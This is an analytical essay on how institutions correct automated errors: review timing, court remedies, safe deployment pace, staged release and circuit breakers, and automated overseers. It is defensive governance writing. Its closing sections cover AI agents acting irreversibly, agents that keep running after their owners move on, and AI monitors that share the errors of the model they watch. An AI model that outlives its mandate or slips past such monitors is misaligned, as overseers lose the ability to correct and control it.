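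| What the corrector adjusts | A real loop? | What to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an unlawful method continues | No, one order ends it | Accumulated harm |
| An insurer's refusal rate, reviewed every quarter | Yes | Wrongful refusals, then wasteful approvals |
| The strictness of a fraud check | Yes, if losses tighten it and complaints loosen it | Innocent people under suspicion, then undetected fraud |
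| The threshold of a content filter | Yes, and users adapt to it | Swings between censorship and abuse |
| The number of reviewers at a tribunal | Yes, if funding follows the backlog | Too few trained staff, then too many |

WISeR could become a feedback loop if Medicare tightened or relaxed the companies' criteria each time new usage figures arrived. Medicare would be responding to data several months old, and tightening or relaxing the criteria too much would do harm.

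A late correction can also fail without causing any swing. In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, which Itkin (2026) cites in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, removing illegal online content had a negligible effect once removal took longer than about two weeks. Presumably most people who would see the content have seen it by then. In such a case the response has to be faster, and making it gentler doesn't help.

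Correcting faster also doesn't fix poor judgment about individual cases. In the same paper, Itkin simulated an authority that was both slow and prone to mislabelling harmless content as dangerous. The delay caused instability and the mislabelling caused wrongful punishment, but neither made the other's effect noticeably worse, so an institution with both problems has to solve them separately.

### Recognising overshoot in data

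The most direct check is to calculate bτ from the corrector's own records. Suppose an insurer refused 16 per cent of requests against a target of 10, and the regulator ordered a cut of three points within a month. The regulator was trying to remove half of the six-point excess per month, so b was 0.5. The delay τ is the time between the decisions behind the 16 per cent figure and the date the cut took effect. If several past corrections give a bτ above about 0.6, the regulator should respond more gently or get fresher figures before it acts again.

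Swings in the institution's results are a further sign of overshoot. Near the stability limit, a full swing takes about four times the delay, and swings that fade quickly take longer. The analyst should plot the results by the date of each decision, because plotting by report date would hide the delay. If overshoot is causing the swings, the corrector's strongest demands will take effect around the time the deviation has already disappeared.

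Swings caused by overshoot can look very similar to an ordinary seasonal pattern. A three-month delay produces swings that repeat about once a year, so an analyst could easily blame winter illness or the tax calendar. To tell the two causes apart, the corrector can halve its response in one region and leave it unchanged in another. Swings caused by overshoot should shrink where the response is weaker, whereas seasonal ones should continue in both regions.

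Small swings may be hard to distinguish from chance variation. If auditors check 200 decisions a month and the true refusal rate is a steady 10 per cent, chance alone will often move the measured rate between 6 and 14 per cent. Itkin expects that swings in a varied population will worsen gradually, without a sudden change at the critical delay, and that people may mistake them for normal fluctuations until they become large.

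Waiting for a clear pattern also takes too long when the corrector is slow. An analyst needs at least two full swings to tell a cycle from a single rise and fall, and two swings take about eight times the delay. For a delay of 40 weeks, that is more than six years. A slow corrector therefore has to rely on calculating bτ, which it can do before it issues its first order.

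## Deciding which decisions need a check before they take effect

When errors are likely to be corrected late, an institution can try to stop them before they do harm. It can require a reviewer to finish checking a decision before anyone loses anything, or it can announce the decision but delay its effect for a fixed time (a "hold") so that people can object. Alternatively, it can let the decision take effect at once and rely on later review. Later review costs least and keeps the process fast, but it protects people only if someone can still undo the damage by then.

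### What a correction can still undo

| Can a correction undo it? | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In full | A tax agency gives a worker the wrong tax code and corrects it before payday | Nothing |
| Partly, with money | An agency stops a disabled person's benefit and repays it a year later | Debts, and perhaps a lost home |
| Not at all | Software sends a woman's new address to the violent partner she left | He knows where she lives |

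The same decision can move down this table as time passes. A family whose rent money stops on Monday and returns on Wednesday has lost little, but after three months without it, they may have lost their home. The institution therefore needs to know how long the harm stays repairable and how long review actually takes.

Whether decisions can be reversed also depends on how many there are. An official can cancel one mistaken debt in minutes, but Australia took years to refund the money it collected through Robodebt. Before an institution calls its decisions reversible, it should test whether it can reverse a whole month of them.

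Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A bank that blocks a suspicious transfer can release it the next day, but it may never recover money that a thief has withdrawn. American courts have long accepted the same reasoning for public health. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize food unfit to eat and hold the hearing afterwards.

#### Undoing what an AI agent has done

An AI agent can take both reversible and irreversible steps in a single task. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a rollback needs a clearly defined "safe state" to return to, which may not exist once an agent has acted irreversibly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless calls for people to be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state. The Act's duties for such systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

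Suppose an agent at a benefits office changes 3,000 records overnight, emails the claimants and cancels their payments. Staff can restore the previous day's records from a backup, but this also erases any correct changes made since. It doesn't unsend the emails or clear the rent arrears that have already built up.

Classifying each action separately makes more sense than classifying the agent as a whole. The agent can draft letters freely, but a person should check before it sends, pays, deletes or discloses anything if staff could not undo the action. Staff should also practise restoring records before they rely on being able to do so.

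### When a hearing must come first

American courts have argued for decades about which decisions need a hearing before they take effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court considered how New York City stopped welfare payments. The city gave seven days' notice and let recipients send a written statement to a senior official. A full hearing came only after payments had stopped, and recipients who won got back pay. State rules promised a hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within another twelve, but the Court learned at oral argument that officials did not meet these limits.

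The Court ruled that recipients must be able to appear in person, present evidence and question witnesses before their payments stop, although the hearing can be informal. Otherwise an eligible person may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court added that someone who has to spend the day finding food is less able to fight the decision. A wrongful cut can therefore take longer to correct.

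The city objected to the cost. The Court accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people and probably never recover the money, but thought prompt hearings and better use of staff would limit the expense. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, did not believe the Constitution required the government to keep paying people it had decided were ineligible. He also predicted that officials would investigate new applicants for longer, leaving them destitute in the meantime. The risk of longer investigations is a serious objection, because a check before payments end does little good if it delays aid to new applicants.

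*Goldberg* requires a hearing only if the recipient asks for one, so the rule works like a hold with review on request.

#### The three factors in Mathews

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out a more general test. Courts weigh three factors:

- The private interest that the decision affects.
- The risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an additional procedure would probably reduce it.
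- The public interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the additional procedure.

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials concluded from medical reports that he had recovered and stopped the payments. Anyone in his position waited more than a year from the cut to a decision after a hearing. The Supreme Court still ruled, by six votes to two, that he had no right to a hearing before the payments stopped. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court expected most recipients to have other resources or to qualify for other aid. It also thought that written medical evidence was more reliable than the disputed testimony common in welfare cases, and it expected most people to ask for a hearing if their payments continued until it was decided.

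The two sides disagreed about the risk of error. Claimants who reached a hearing won 58.6 per cent of the time, but only 12.2 per cent of all adverse decisions were reversed at any stage. About three-quarters of those reversals came at the first internal review, typically within two months, so only 3.3 per cent of all adverse decisions were reversed later. The lower figures count every decision that nobody appealed as correct, so they may understate the errors. But the Court noted that claimants could submit new evidence, so a reversal did not always mean that the first decision had been wrong when officials made it.

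In dissent, Justice William Brennan called the Court's view of the hardship speculative. Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. The majority reasoned that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That is reasonable for choosing a default, but an agency can often identify the exceptions in advance, for example by asking whether a claimant has any other income.

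*Mathews* is probably the better guide for most automated decisions, because its factors apply to any kind of loss and require an estimate of what a check would achieve. *Goldberg* is still better for decisions that would take away money people need to live on.

### Court orders that freeze a decision

A person who had no hearing before a decision can ask a court for an interim order suspending it until the court rules. American courts generally look at whether the applicant is likely to win, whether they would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and how the order would affect the other side and the public. The trial court in Eldridge's case ordered officials to resume his benefits while it considered his claim. The Supreme Court let him sue without finishing the agency's internal appeals, partly because he plausibly argued that back pay could not repair the harm.

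Interim orders are useful when a prior check has failed or never happened. But most people who lose a benefit cannot find a lawyer within days, and courts usually regard lost money alone as repairable. So an institution that makes thousands of decisions a week cannot rely on interim orders as its main safeguard.

#### When the dispute ends before the courts do

Some decisions are fully carried out before the courts finish reviewing them. In 2012 the Department of Veterans Affairs hired a company to provide an emergency messaging service at four medical centres. Kingdomware, a firm owned by a disabled veteran, argued that the department should first have checked whether veteran-owned firms could do the work at a fair price. The Government Accountability Office agreed but could only recommend a remedy, which the department refused. The work ended in May 2013, according to the Supreme Court's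 2016 opinion (reproduced by FindLaw). By the time the Court ruled unanimously for Kingdomware three years later, no judge could stop the contract or award it again.

Courts normally dismiss a case once a ruling can no longer affect the parties, but they make an exception for disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The Federal Circuit (2021), an appeals court, quotes the two conditions: the challenged action must be too short for courts to review fully before it ends, and the same party must reasonably expect to face it again. In *Kingdomware*, the Supreme Court applied the exception because two years is too short for full review.

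The exception lets a court settle the law for future cases, but it does not restore what the claimant lost. An interim order may not help much either. In its brief, the Justice Department (2015) agreed that the case should continue, and noted that a stay can extend the time for review of some contracts but "cannot prevent a fixed end date from arriving".

An institution should therefore assume that a one-year contract, a school place or a seasonal work permit will end before the highest court can rule on it. The two-year figure covers the whole route to the Supreme Court, but a trial judge may act within days. A claim for unpaid money usually survives, so a benefit cut can remain in dispute for much longer.

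### Orders that protect everyone affected

A court order that protects only one claimant may leave everyone else subject to the policy being challenged. Federal trial judges had increasingly issued "universal injunctions", which barred the government from applying a policy to anyone. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that these orders probably exceed the powers Congress has given the federal courts.

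Three judges had issued injunctions blocking an executive order by President Donald Trump that denied citizenship to some children born in the United States. The Supreme Court limited the injunctions to what each plaintiff needed for complete relief, without deciding whether the executive order was lawful. An injunction covering one pregnant woman's child would fully protect her, so it did not have to cover other families. Several states argued that only a nationwide injunction would protect them, because families move between states, and the Court left that question to the lower courts.

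Suppose a federal agency's software wrongly cuts benefits for 50,000 people and three of them sue. Under *CASA*, a judge may be able to protect only those three while the case continues. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt also covered only the people who had brought those cases.

The plaintiffs can still bring a class action, in which a few people represent everyone in the same position. The group must share questions of law or fact, have representatives with typical claims who will protect the others' interests, and be too large for its members to sue together in the ordinary way. A challenge to a faulty formula applied to everyone should meet these requirements more easily than a challenge to a series of medical refusals that depend on each patient's condition.

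E&E News' *Supreme Court takes aim at nationwide injunctions* reports that the Maryland plaintiffs asked for emergency approval of a class shortly after the ruling. Less than two weeks later, a New Hampshire judge provisionally approved a class in a separate case and blocked the citizenship order for its members. Class actions can therefore be fast, at least when experienced lawyers are ready and the stakes are obvious.

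The justices disagreed about how well this route would work. AILA, an association of immigration lawyers, quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which calls class actions "cumbersome". The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, summarises Justice Samuel Alito's opposite worry that judges might approve classes too readily and so get around the ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* notes that the decision left open several possible routes to wider relief. For example, the Court did not decide whether judges can set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. Even so, a planner cannot count on the first successful lawsuit to stop the whole process.

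### One benefit cut at two paces

The *Mathews* factors can be turned into a rough calculation. A prior check is worth its cost if

error share × share of errors the check catches × harm of one error > cost of one check.

Suppose an agency's software stops a benefit of £100 a week, and 2 per cent of the cuts are wrong. Everyone wrongly cut off appeals and is eventually repaid, but each week of waiting does £150 of harm through debt and missed meals. A check takes a reviewer an hour, costs £50 and catches 80 per cent of the errors. It also delays each cut by a week, so the agency pays another £100 to each of the 98 per cent of people who are not entitled to it. Checking therefore costs an average of £148 per cut.

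If the agency raises its pace from 400 cuts a week to 20,000, the harm prevented and the cost of checking both rise fiftyfold, so the pace alone does not change the answer. But suppose the faster pace also overloads the appeals tribunal, and the wait for a decision grows from 20 weeks to 80:

| | 400 cuts a week | 20,000 cuts a week |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of one wrongful cut | £3,000 | £12,000 |
| Harm that a check prevents, per cut | £48 | £192 |
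| Cost of a check, per cut | £148 | £148 |
| Error share at which a check breaks even | 6% | About 1.5% |
| Reviewers needed, at 30 hours a week each | 13 | 667 |

The check is worth its cost at the faster pace but not at the slower one. At the faster pace, the agency would need 667 reviewers. If it cannot hire them, it could fund the tribunal well enough to bring the wait back to 20 weeks, and the check would again cost more than it saved. If it can do neither, it has to slow down. Asking a small team to check everything would not help, since reviewers with too little time tend to approve whatever they see.

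The calculation leaves out people who never appeal. The harm to them may last much longer than 80 weeks, so a real agency should expect a check to be worth more than calculated here.

#### When every case has the same error

Now suppose that, instead of scattered errors, there is a 2 per cent chance that the rule behind every cut is unlawful. The calculation for a single cut still gives the same answer. But if the rule is unlawful and nobody stops it for 30 weeks, the agency wrongs 12,000 people at the slower pace and 600,000 at the faster one.

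Checking every file will not reveal such an error if the reviewers apply the same rule. Testing the rule before launch, by having a lawyer and an experienced official work through 200 real cases without using the software's answers, is much more effective. Even if the rule gives the wrong result in only 1 per cent of cases, a random sample of 200 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of those cases.

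The test costs £100,000 at any pace, at £500 a case. Even if the harm is only £3,000 per person, the average harm at stake is £720,000 at the slower pace and £36 million at the faster one. When errors are shared, a higher pace therefore strengthens the argument for checking the rule much more than the argument for checking each decision.

The people who run the test also need the power to block the launch. Government lawyers questioned Robodebt's method before it started, and the government went ahead anyway.

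### How long a hold should last

A hold gives the institution time to find a shared fault before any decision takes effect. If the hold lasts d weeks and the institution cancels all pending decisions once it confirms the fault, the harm from one-off errors falls from q × h × r × τ to

H = q × h × r × (τ − d),

or to zero if d is at least as long as τ. An institution that can find and stop its own faults within three weeks could prevent all of this harm with a four-week hold. The same hold would have prevented less than 3 per cent of it under Robodebt, which took 177 weeks to stop. Holds therefore work well with a fast internal supervisor but do little to compensate for a slow court.

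Auditors also need to check enough cases during the hold to detect a fault in time. In the earlier sampling example, they needed about 109 cases on average to notice that errors had risen from 2 to 10 per cent. If stopping the process takes a week, a four-week hold leaves three weeks to detect the fault, so they would need to audit at least 37 cases a week.

The cost of a hold depends on which decision it delays. Delaying the collection of a £1,000 debt by four weeks costs the agency about £4 in interest at 5 per cent a year. Delaying the benefit cut in the example by four weeks costs £392 in payments, more than twice as much as a prior check. A hold is therefore a good default for debt notices, where the recipient may also need time to find old payslips. For benefit cuts, the agency can reduce the cost by shortening the hold for people with other income.

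People also have to receive the notice, understand it and be able to respond. If it goes to an old address or is unclear, the hold only postpones the harm. The notice should state the reason for the decision, and an objection should keep the decision on hold until someone has answered it.

### Does speed matter in itself?

So far, speed has mattered because it multiplies errors and because people wait for a remedy. In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) argues that the speed of automated decisions also involves moral choices of its own. He considers how long a decision takes, when it comes, how often the system makes one, and how people experience it.

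A social media post may read like a death threat, but later messages may show that it was a joke between friends about a surprise party. A filter that evaluates the post immediately cannot use those messages, so waiting helps more than improving the model.

Constant assessment also gives people less time to notice a mistake and make up for it. And institutions may give some people more time than others. Facebook routed posts by celebrities and politicians to slower, more careful reviewers, while ordinary users' posts could come down at once. Some American lenders install devices that can disable a car as soon as a borrower with poor credit misses a payment, while borrowers with better credit have time to catch up. Susser argues that such unequal treatment implies that only some people are worth the time.

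He also warns that a fast decision may just move the work of careful thought to the appeals process. The *Mathews* calculation can include that work, as long as the planner counts the appeals. Unequal time is harder to include in the calculation, because it can be unfair even if both groups suffer the same number of errors. An institution can check for it by comparing how long different groups have between receiving a notice and the notice taking effect.

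Susser does not claim that speed is always bad, and he calls his ideas about how people experience it speculative. His argument is weak where the facts are complete and nobody needs to reply. For example, if an agency starts paying a pension on someone's birthday, waiting would only delay the money.

#### The case against checking every decision

Palmer (2026), who runs cyber defence for a small island state, argues in *The red flag for AI?* that checking every decision would waste the main advantage of AI. He compares such checks to a British law of 1865 that required someone to carry a red flag sixty yards ahead of each self-propelled vehicle. He accepts that AI can repeat one error at scale, but thinks that testing before launch, live monitoring, automatic stops and rapid correction control this risk better than having a person check every decision first. He would keep human review for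 a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual.

He also quotes the Global Privacy Assembly, a body of data protection regulators, which takes the opposite view. In 2025 it said that human oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after they have felt a decision's effects. This is true of a disclosed address, but too strong for a wrong tax code that the agency corrects before payday.

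The worked example supports part of Palmer's argument, since testing the rule and speeding up appeals were both better value than reading every file. But his argument depends on how quickly real institutions correct themselves, and he offers no data on this. He compares good governance to brakes, which let a car travel safely at speed. Brakes work because the driver sees the danger and stops within seconds, whereas Robodebt continued for years after a tribunal member had explained what was wrong with it. Palmer also suggests using a different AI model as a reviewer, but this helps less than it seems if the two models make the same mistakes.

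His exception for serious decisions may cover few cases at a company that uses AI mostly to sort emails, but it covers most of the work at a welfare agency that stops payments.

Palmer's approach is better when the institution can detect a fault within days, stop it without a court and fully repair the damage. Susser's concerns matter more when evidence takes time to emerge, when the affected person has something to add, or when the harm starts before an appeal can finish. An institution can often combine the two by approving claims immediately and slowing down only when it intends to refuse or withdraw something. This preserves most of the speed that people benefit from.

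### A procedure for choosing

An institution can apply the following steps to each type of decision:

1. Test the rule on real cases before launch, and let the testers block it.
2. Estimate how long the harm from an error stays repairable for the most vulnerable people likely to receive the decision.
3. Find out how long correction really takes, using the time within which nine out of ten appeals finish. If correction comes before the harm becomes irreparable, rely on later review and random audits.
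4. If correction would come too late, estimate the harm of waiting. If waiting does little harm and people can realistically object, use a hold.
5. If people can't realistically object, or a hold would cost more than a check, require a prior check. Reduce the pace if there aren't enough reviewers.
6. If waiting could do greater irreparable harm than acting, act first and finish the review within hours or days.

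Applied to some common decisions, the steps give these results:

| Decision | Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a routine benefit claim | Later review | Delay hurts the claimant, and the agency can absorb a small loss |
| Sending a debt notice after a data match | Hold | The agency can collect later, and the recipient needs time to find evidence |
| Stopping a benefit that someone lives on | Prior check | Hardship begins within days |
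| Refusing urgent medical treatment | Prior check by a clinician within hours | Both a wrong refusal and a slow answer can do permanent harm |
| Disclosing a protected address | Prior check every time | Nobody can undo it |
| Blocking a suspicious bank transfer | Act first, review the same day | The money may be gone by the time a check is finished |

The institution should repeat the third step whenever its pace or the appeals backlog changes. A decision that was safe to review later when appeals took a month may need a prior check once appeals take a year.

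## Setting the pace of deployment and the means to stop it

An institution that has estimated its error share and its correctors' delay can turn them into a speed limit. It needs one more number, the harm budget Hmax, which is the most harm it may do before a corrector stops a fault. For harms that happen all at once, rearranging H = q × h × r × τ gives the highest safe pace:

r = Hmax / (q × h × τ).

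Suppose an agency raises debts from a data match and has a harm budget of £300,000. Each wrongful debt does £400 of harm, 5 per cent of debts are wrong, and a tribunal would take 50 weeks to stop them. The highest safe pace is 300 debts a week. If the tribunal took 100 weeks, the highest safe pace would be 150.

It falls faster when the harm continues until correction, as it does when an agency stops a benefit. If each wrongful decision costs someone c a week, the limit becomes r = 2Hmax / (q × c × τ²), so doubling τ cuts the safe pace to a quarter:

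| Type of harm | Safe pace if τ is 50 weeks | Safe pace if τ is 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| £400 at once | 300 a week | 150 a week |
| £100 a week until correction | 48 a week | 12 a week |

These are central estimates, and a careful agency would use high ones. With an error share of 9 per cent and a delay of 100 weeks, the agency could safely raise at most 83 debts a week. If the rule were unlawful, every debt would be wrong, and the limit would fall to 15 a week over 50 weeks. Automating a process that slow would make little sense, which is a good reason to test the rule before launch.

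The formula also gives the time allowed for correction at a given pace. If the agency wants to raise 3,000 debts a week, someone has to be able to stop a fault within five weeks. No ordinary tribunal will act that quickly, so the agency needs a faster way to stop.

Managers who gain from a higher pace shouldn't set the harm budget alone, because other people bear the harm. A minister or regulator could set it in public, with separate budgets for harms that can't be measured in money, such as evictions. The agency would then calculate the pace each budget allows and keep to the lowest.

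### Widening in stages

In a staged release, the institution applies the software to a small share of cases and waits long enough to detect a fault before expanding its use. Suppose the agency can audit 30 debts a week. The CUSUM test described earlier needs about 109 audited cases, on average, to detect that errors have risen from 2 to 10 per cent, which takes nearly four weeks. At 3,000 debts a week, the agency would issue incorrect debts to about 1,090 people in that time. If it started with 1 per cent of cases, the same auditors could check every debt, and the errors would affect about 11 people.

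Because 109 cases is only an average, the agency should wait longer than four weeks before widening deployment. If it waited seven weeks, it would catch a fault of this size more than nine times in ten.

The first cases should be a random sample, because volunteers and simple cases make the software look better than it is. Every later stage also needs to run for the full detection time, because some faults appear only at scale. HMRC's Child Benefit checks, for example, lost their experienced staff between the pilot and the full rollout.

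#### CrowdStrike: withdrawn in 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors customers' computers for attacks. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The update made Windows crash. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that it affected about 8.5 million devices. These were under 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines.

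CrowdStrike withdrew the update a little over an hour after releasing it, but this protected only machines that had not yet received it. Some of the others kept crashing before they could download the corrected file, and customers had to repair many machines by hand, using a workaround in CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. Repairs took days, and about 99 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were online on 29 July, ten days after the release, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

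CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay a version or two behind. The faulty update was a different type, meant for responding quickly to new methods of attack, and was not released in stages. An automatic validator approved it because of a bug in the validator. Staff trusted the validator, partly because four earlier updates of the same type had worked. Afterwards, CrowdStrike promised to release these updates in stages too.

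If the company had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the machines and waited 78 minutes, roughly 85,000 machines would have crashed. Waiting leaves customers exposed to new attacks for longer, but a delay of a few hours would probably have been worth it. When a release spreads faster than anyone can repair its effects, an institution should rely more on releasing in stages than on its ability to reverse the release.

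### Stop triggers in financial markets

Stock exchanges have long used stop triggers, which they call circuit breakers. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges agreed to stop all trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell by 400. This history appears in the *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets.

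The thresholds have needed repeated adjustment. The lower trigger was 350 points by October 1997, when a breaker first stopped the market, but the index had risen so far that this was a fall of only 4.5 per cent. Trading resumed after half an hour, and prices fell to the next trigger. The SEC then approved triggers set in percentages instead of points, with the first halt at 10 per cent.

#### The flash crash of 2010

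On 6 May 2010 the market fell by 9 per cent and then rebounded without reaching the 10 per cent trigger, but a much smaller circuit breaker did act. A fund manager's program had been selling large numbers of E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the exchange's software automatically paused trading in these contracts for five seconds at 2:45:28 pm. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover, even though the program kept selling until 2:51.

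The timing suggests that the five-second pause may have caused the recovery, though a single case doesn't prove it. Advisers quoted in FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after important news.

Prices of individual shares had also swung wildly, and exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades. Within weeks the SEC approved breakers for single shares, which pause trading in a share when its price moves by 10 per cent in five minutes, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp* reported. In September it extended them to the large companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some funds, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010). In 2012 the SEC lowered the market-wide triggers to 7, 13 and 20 per cent and cut the shorter halts to 15 minutes.

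The new triggers stopped the market on four days in March 2020. More than 9,000 shares stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC thought the evidence was "not conclusive", though it saw no sign that the halts had done harm.

#### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

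Knight Capital, a large American broker, showed in 2012 what happens without a working trigger. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight was preparing its software for a new trading programme that would start on 1 August. From 27 July, technicians installed the new code on a few servers a day, but they missed one of the eight. That server still held old code, unused since 2003, which a customer's order could now activate by accident. A change in 2005 had left this old code unable to detect when an order was complete. Because the programme itself would start all at once, installing the code in stages could not show how the servers would handle the programme's real orders.

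When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

From about 8:01 in the morning, about an hour and a half before trading began, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails naming the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff also saw a huge position building up in one account as soon as trading began. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but no software enforced it. At the average pace, the position would have passed the limit in under a second.

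Staff then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made them fail the same way as the eighth. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. If they had disconnected it first and then looked for the cause, the bad repair would not have lost any money.

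The SEC had already adopted a rule requiring automatic limits in November 2010, and brokers had to comply during 2011. Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's controls and concluded that these were enough, without considering what would happen if the order system itself went wrong.

### What carries over to public decisions

Market breakers depend on a measurable threshold, authority settled in advance and a tested restart, and a public body can copy all three.

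The threshold has to be a number that someone can check, and it should keep its meaning as the institution grows. An agency that stops after 500 complaints will have the same problem exchanges had when they set their triggers in points. Each time it speeds up, it will reach 500 sooner, even if its error rate stays the same. The share of audited decisions that are wrong works better as a threshold. The flash crash also shows that a fall can be dangerous without reaching the trigger. Exchanges' current rules require them to review the breakers after any 5 per cent fall, and an agency could likewise investigate when its error rate nears the threshold.

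When the authority to stop a process is settled in advance, nobody has to win an argument before it stops. In the Robodebt case, the government took 141 weeks to abandon the method after a tribunal member ruled against it. If two independent rulings against the same method had suspended it automatically, it would probably have stopped in 2017.

Restarting needs as much planning as stopping. American exchanges take part in industry-wide tests of the breakers at least once a year and must report on any halt within six months. For a benefits agency, the triggers might look like this:

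| Trigger | What stops | What has to happen before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits set off the CUSUM alarm | New debts and benefit cuts | An outside auditor confirms the cause and the repair |
| Two tribunal members independently reject the same method | Every decision that uses the method | A court or an independent lawyer approves it |
| The typical appeal takes over 20 weeks | Half of new adverse decisions | The wait falls below 15 weeks |
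| Five weeks pass without a completed audit | New debts and benefit cuts | The auditors finish |

In the third row, the restart threshold is lower than the stop threshold so the process doesn't keep switching on and off. The agency should also restart at a reduced pace and expand deployment again in stages.

Pausing all of the agency's decisions would do more harm than a 15-minute market halt, because a family cannot wait two weeks for rent money. All four triggers therefore stop only decisions against people, and the agency continues to approve and pay claims.

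### Appeals that suspend, approvals that expire

Two legal rules can have a similar effect without any software. The first suspends a decision under appeal until a reviewer has ruled on it. A slow tribunal then delays the institution's own decisions, which gives the institution a reason to want a fast one. If appeals arrive faster than the tribunal can rule on them, a growing number of decisions stay suspended.

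If an appeal suspends only the decision against the person who appeals, and 5 per cent of wronged people appeal, the suspension prevents at most about 5 per cent of the harm. An appeal against the decision-making method could instead suspend every decision that depends on it, once a reviewer has quickly confirmed that the challenge is serious. Without this check, some people would appeal only to gain time.

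Under the second rule, permission to run the process expires unless someone renews it, so the process stops if no one acts. Without an expiry date, a bad rule normally continues until someone corrects it, as the crack cocaine penalties did for decades.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose the same for AI agents, which can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents, while only a fifth had a set process for shutting down agents they no longer needed. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating its figures as rough.

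An approval can also expire after a set number of decisions instead of on a set date. The debt agency's budget allows for Hmax / (q × h), or 15,000 debts, before a correction. A regulator could approve 15,000 at a time and renew the approval only after a random audit. At 3,000 debts a week, the agency would need an audit every five weeks, or twice as often if it doubled its pace.

Renewal can easily become a formality. The Australian government would probably have renewed Robodebt every year if it only had to sign a form. Another body should therefore grant the renewal, and only after seeing an audit and current legal advice.

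### Automated overseers

Making correctors faster also raises the safe pace, and several recent proposals would use software to do this. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that checking records after the event no longer controls risk when AI acts on its own. They want reviewers to have live access to logs, clear routes for raising a problem, and possibly the authority to suspend a system. They think this is feasible only with automation. They also cite a 2026 review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that recommended an AI-based supervisor. It could detect when one shared model causes small problems at many firms at once, a pattern no single firm would see. Microsoft helped fund the research by Reed, Austria and colleagues.

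Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, go further and propose that enforcement run as fast as the AI it controls. They point to attackers who moved from one computer system to the next in 27 seconds, too fast for a person to read an alert and react. In their design, every action by an AI system would pass through a gateway that, normally within a tenth of a second, permits, changes or blocks it, or refers it to a person. They have not built or tested the design.

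Most decisions about people do not need a machine-speed overseer. A debt notice can wait a week with almost no harm, so it is simpler to slow the decision down. The case for a machine-speed overseer is strongest for actions such as bank transfers, where waiting defeats the purpose.

A more basic objection is that the overseer may make the same mistakes as the system it watches. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "one model checking one model is one witness." Kim and colleagues found that models tend to choose the same wrong answers. If an automated overseer shares 60 per cent of the institution's errors and immediately catches 90 per cent of the rest, it catches only 36 per cent of all errors.

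That would still be an improvement if the human correctors carried on as before, since one-off harm would also fall to 64 per cent. But people may check less carefully once they have an automated overseer. If the remaining errors take more than 56 per cent longer to correct, the institution does more harm than it did without the overseer. An overseer with independent errors would let only 10 per cent through, and the benefit would remain even if human correction took almost ten times as long.

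Simple overseers are less likely to share a model's errors. At Knight, a counter comparing incoming and outgoing orders would have found the fault at once. A fixed rule can also stop an agency from sending two debts for the same period or cutting off far more people than usual. Such rules can be faulty, as CrowdStrike's validator was, and they cannot determine whether a refusal was medically right. Rosenbacke and colleagues also note that at NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software that could kill astronauts. An agency could apply the same standard to its overseer.

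A related proposal is to have software enforce the rules on itself. The engineer Rahul Chandel recommends this in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, where he describes a messaging platform that sent two million messages a second but waited weeks for legal reviews. A reader objected that this makes the governor and the governed the same entity. Chandel replied that people would still write the rules, and that he meant routine compliance, not decisions such as medical coverage. With that restriction the proposal is reasonable, but it leaves out most of the decisions where a late correction does serious harm.

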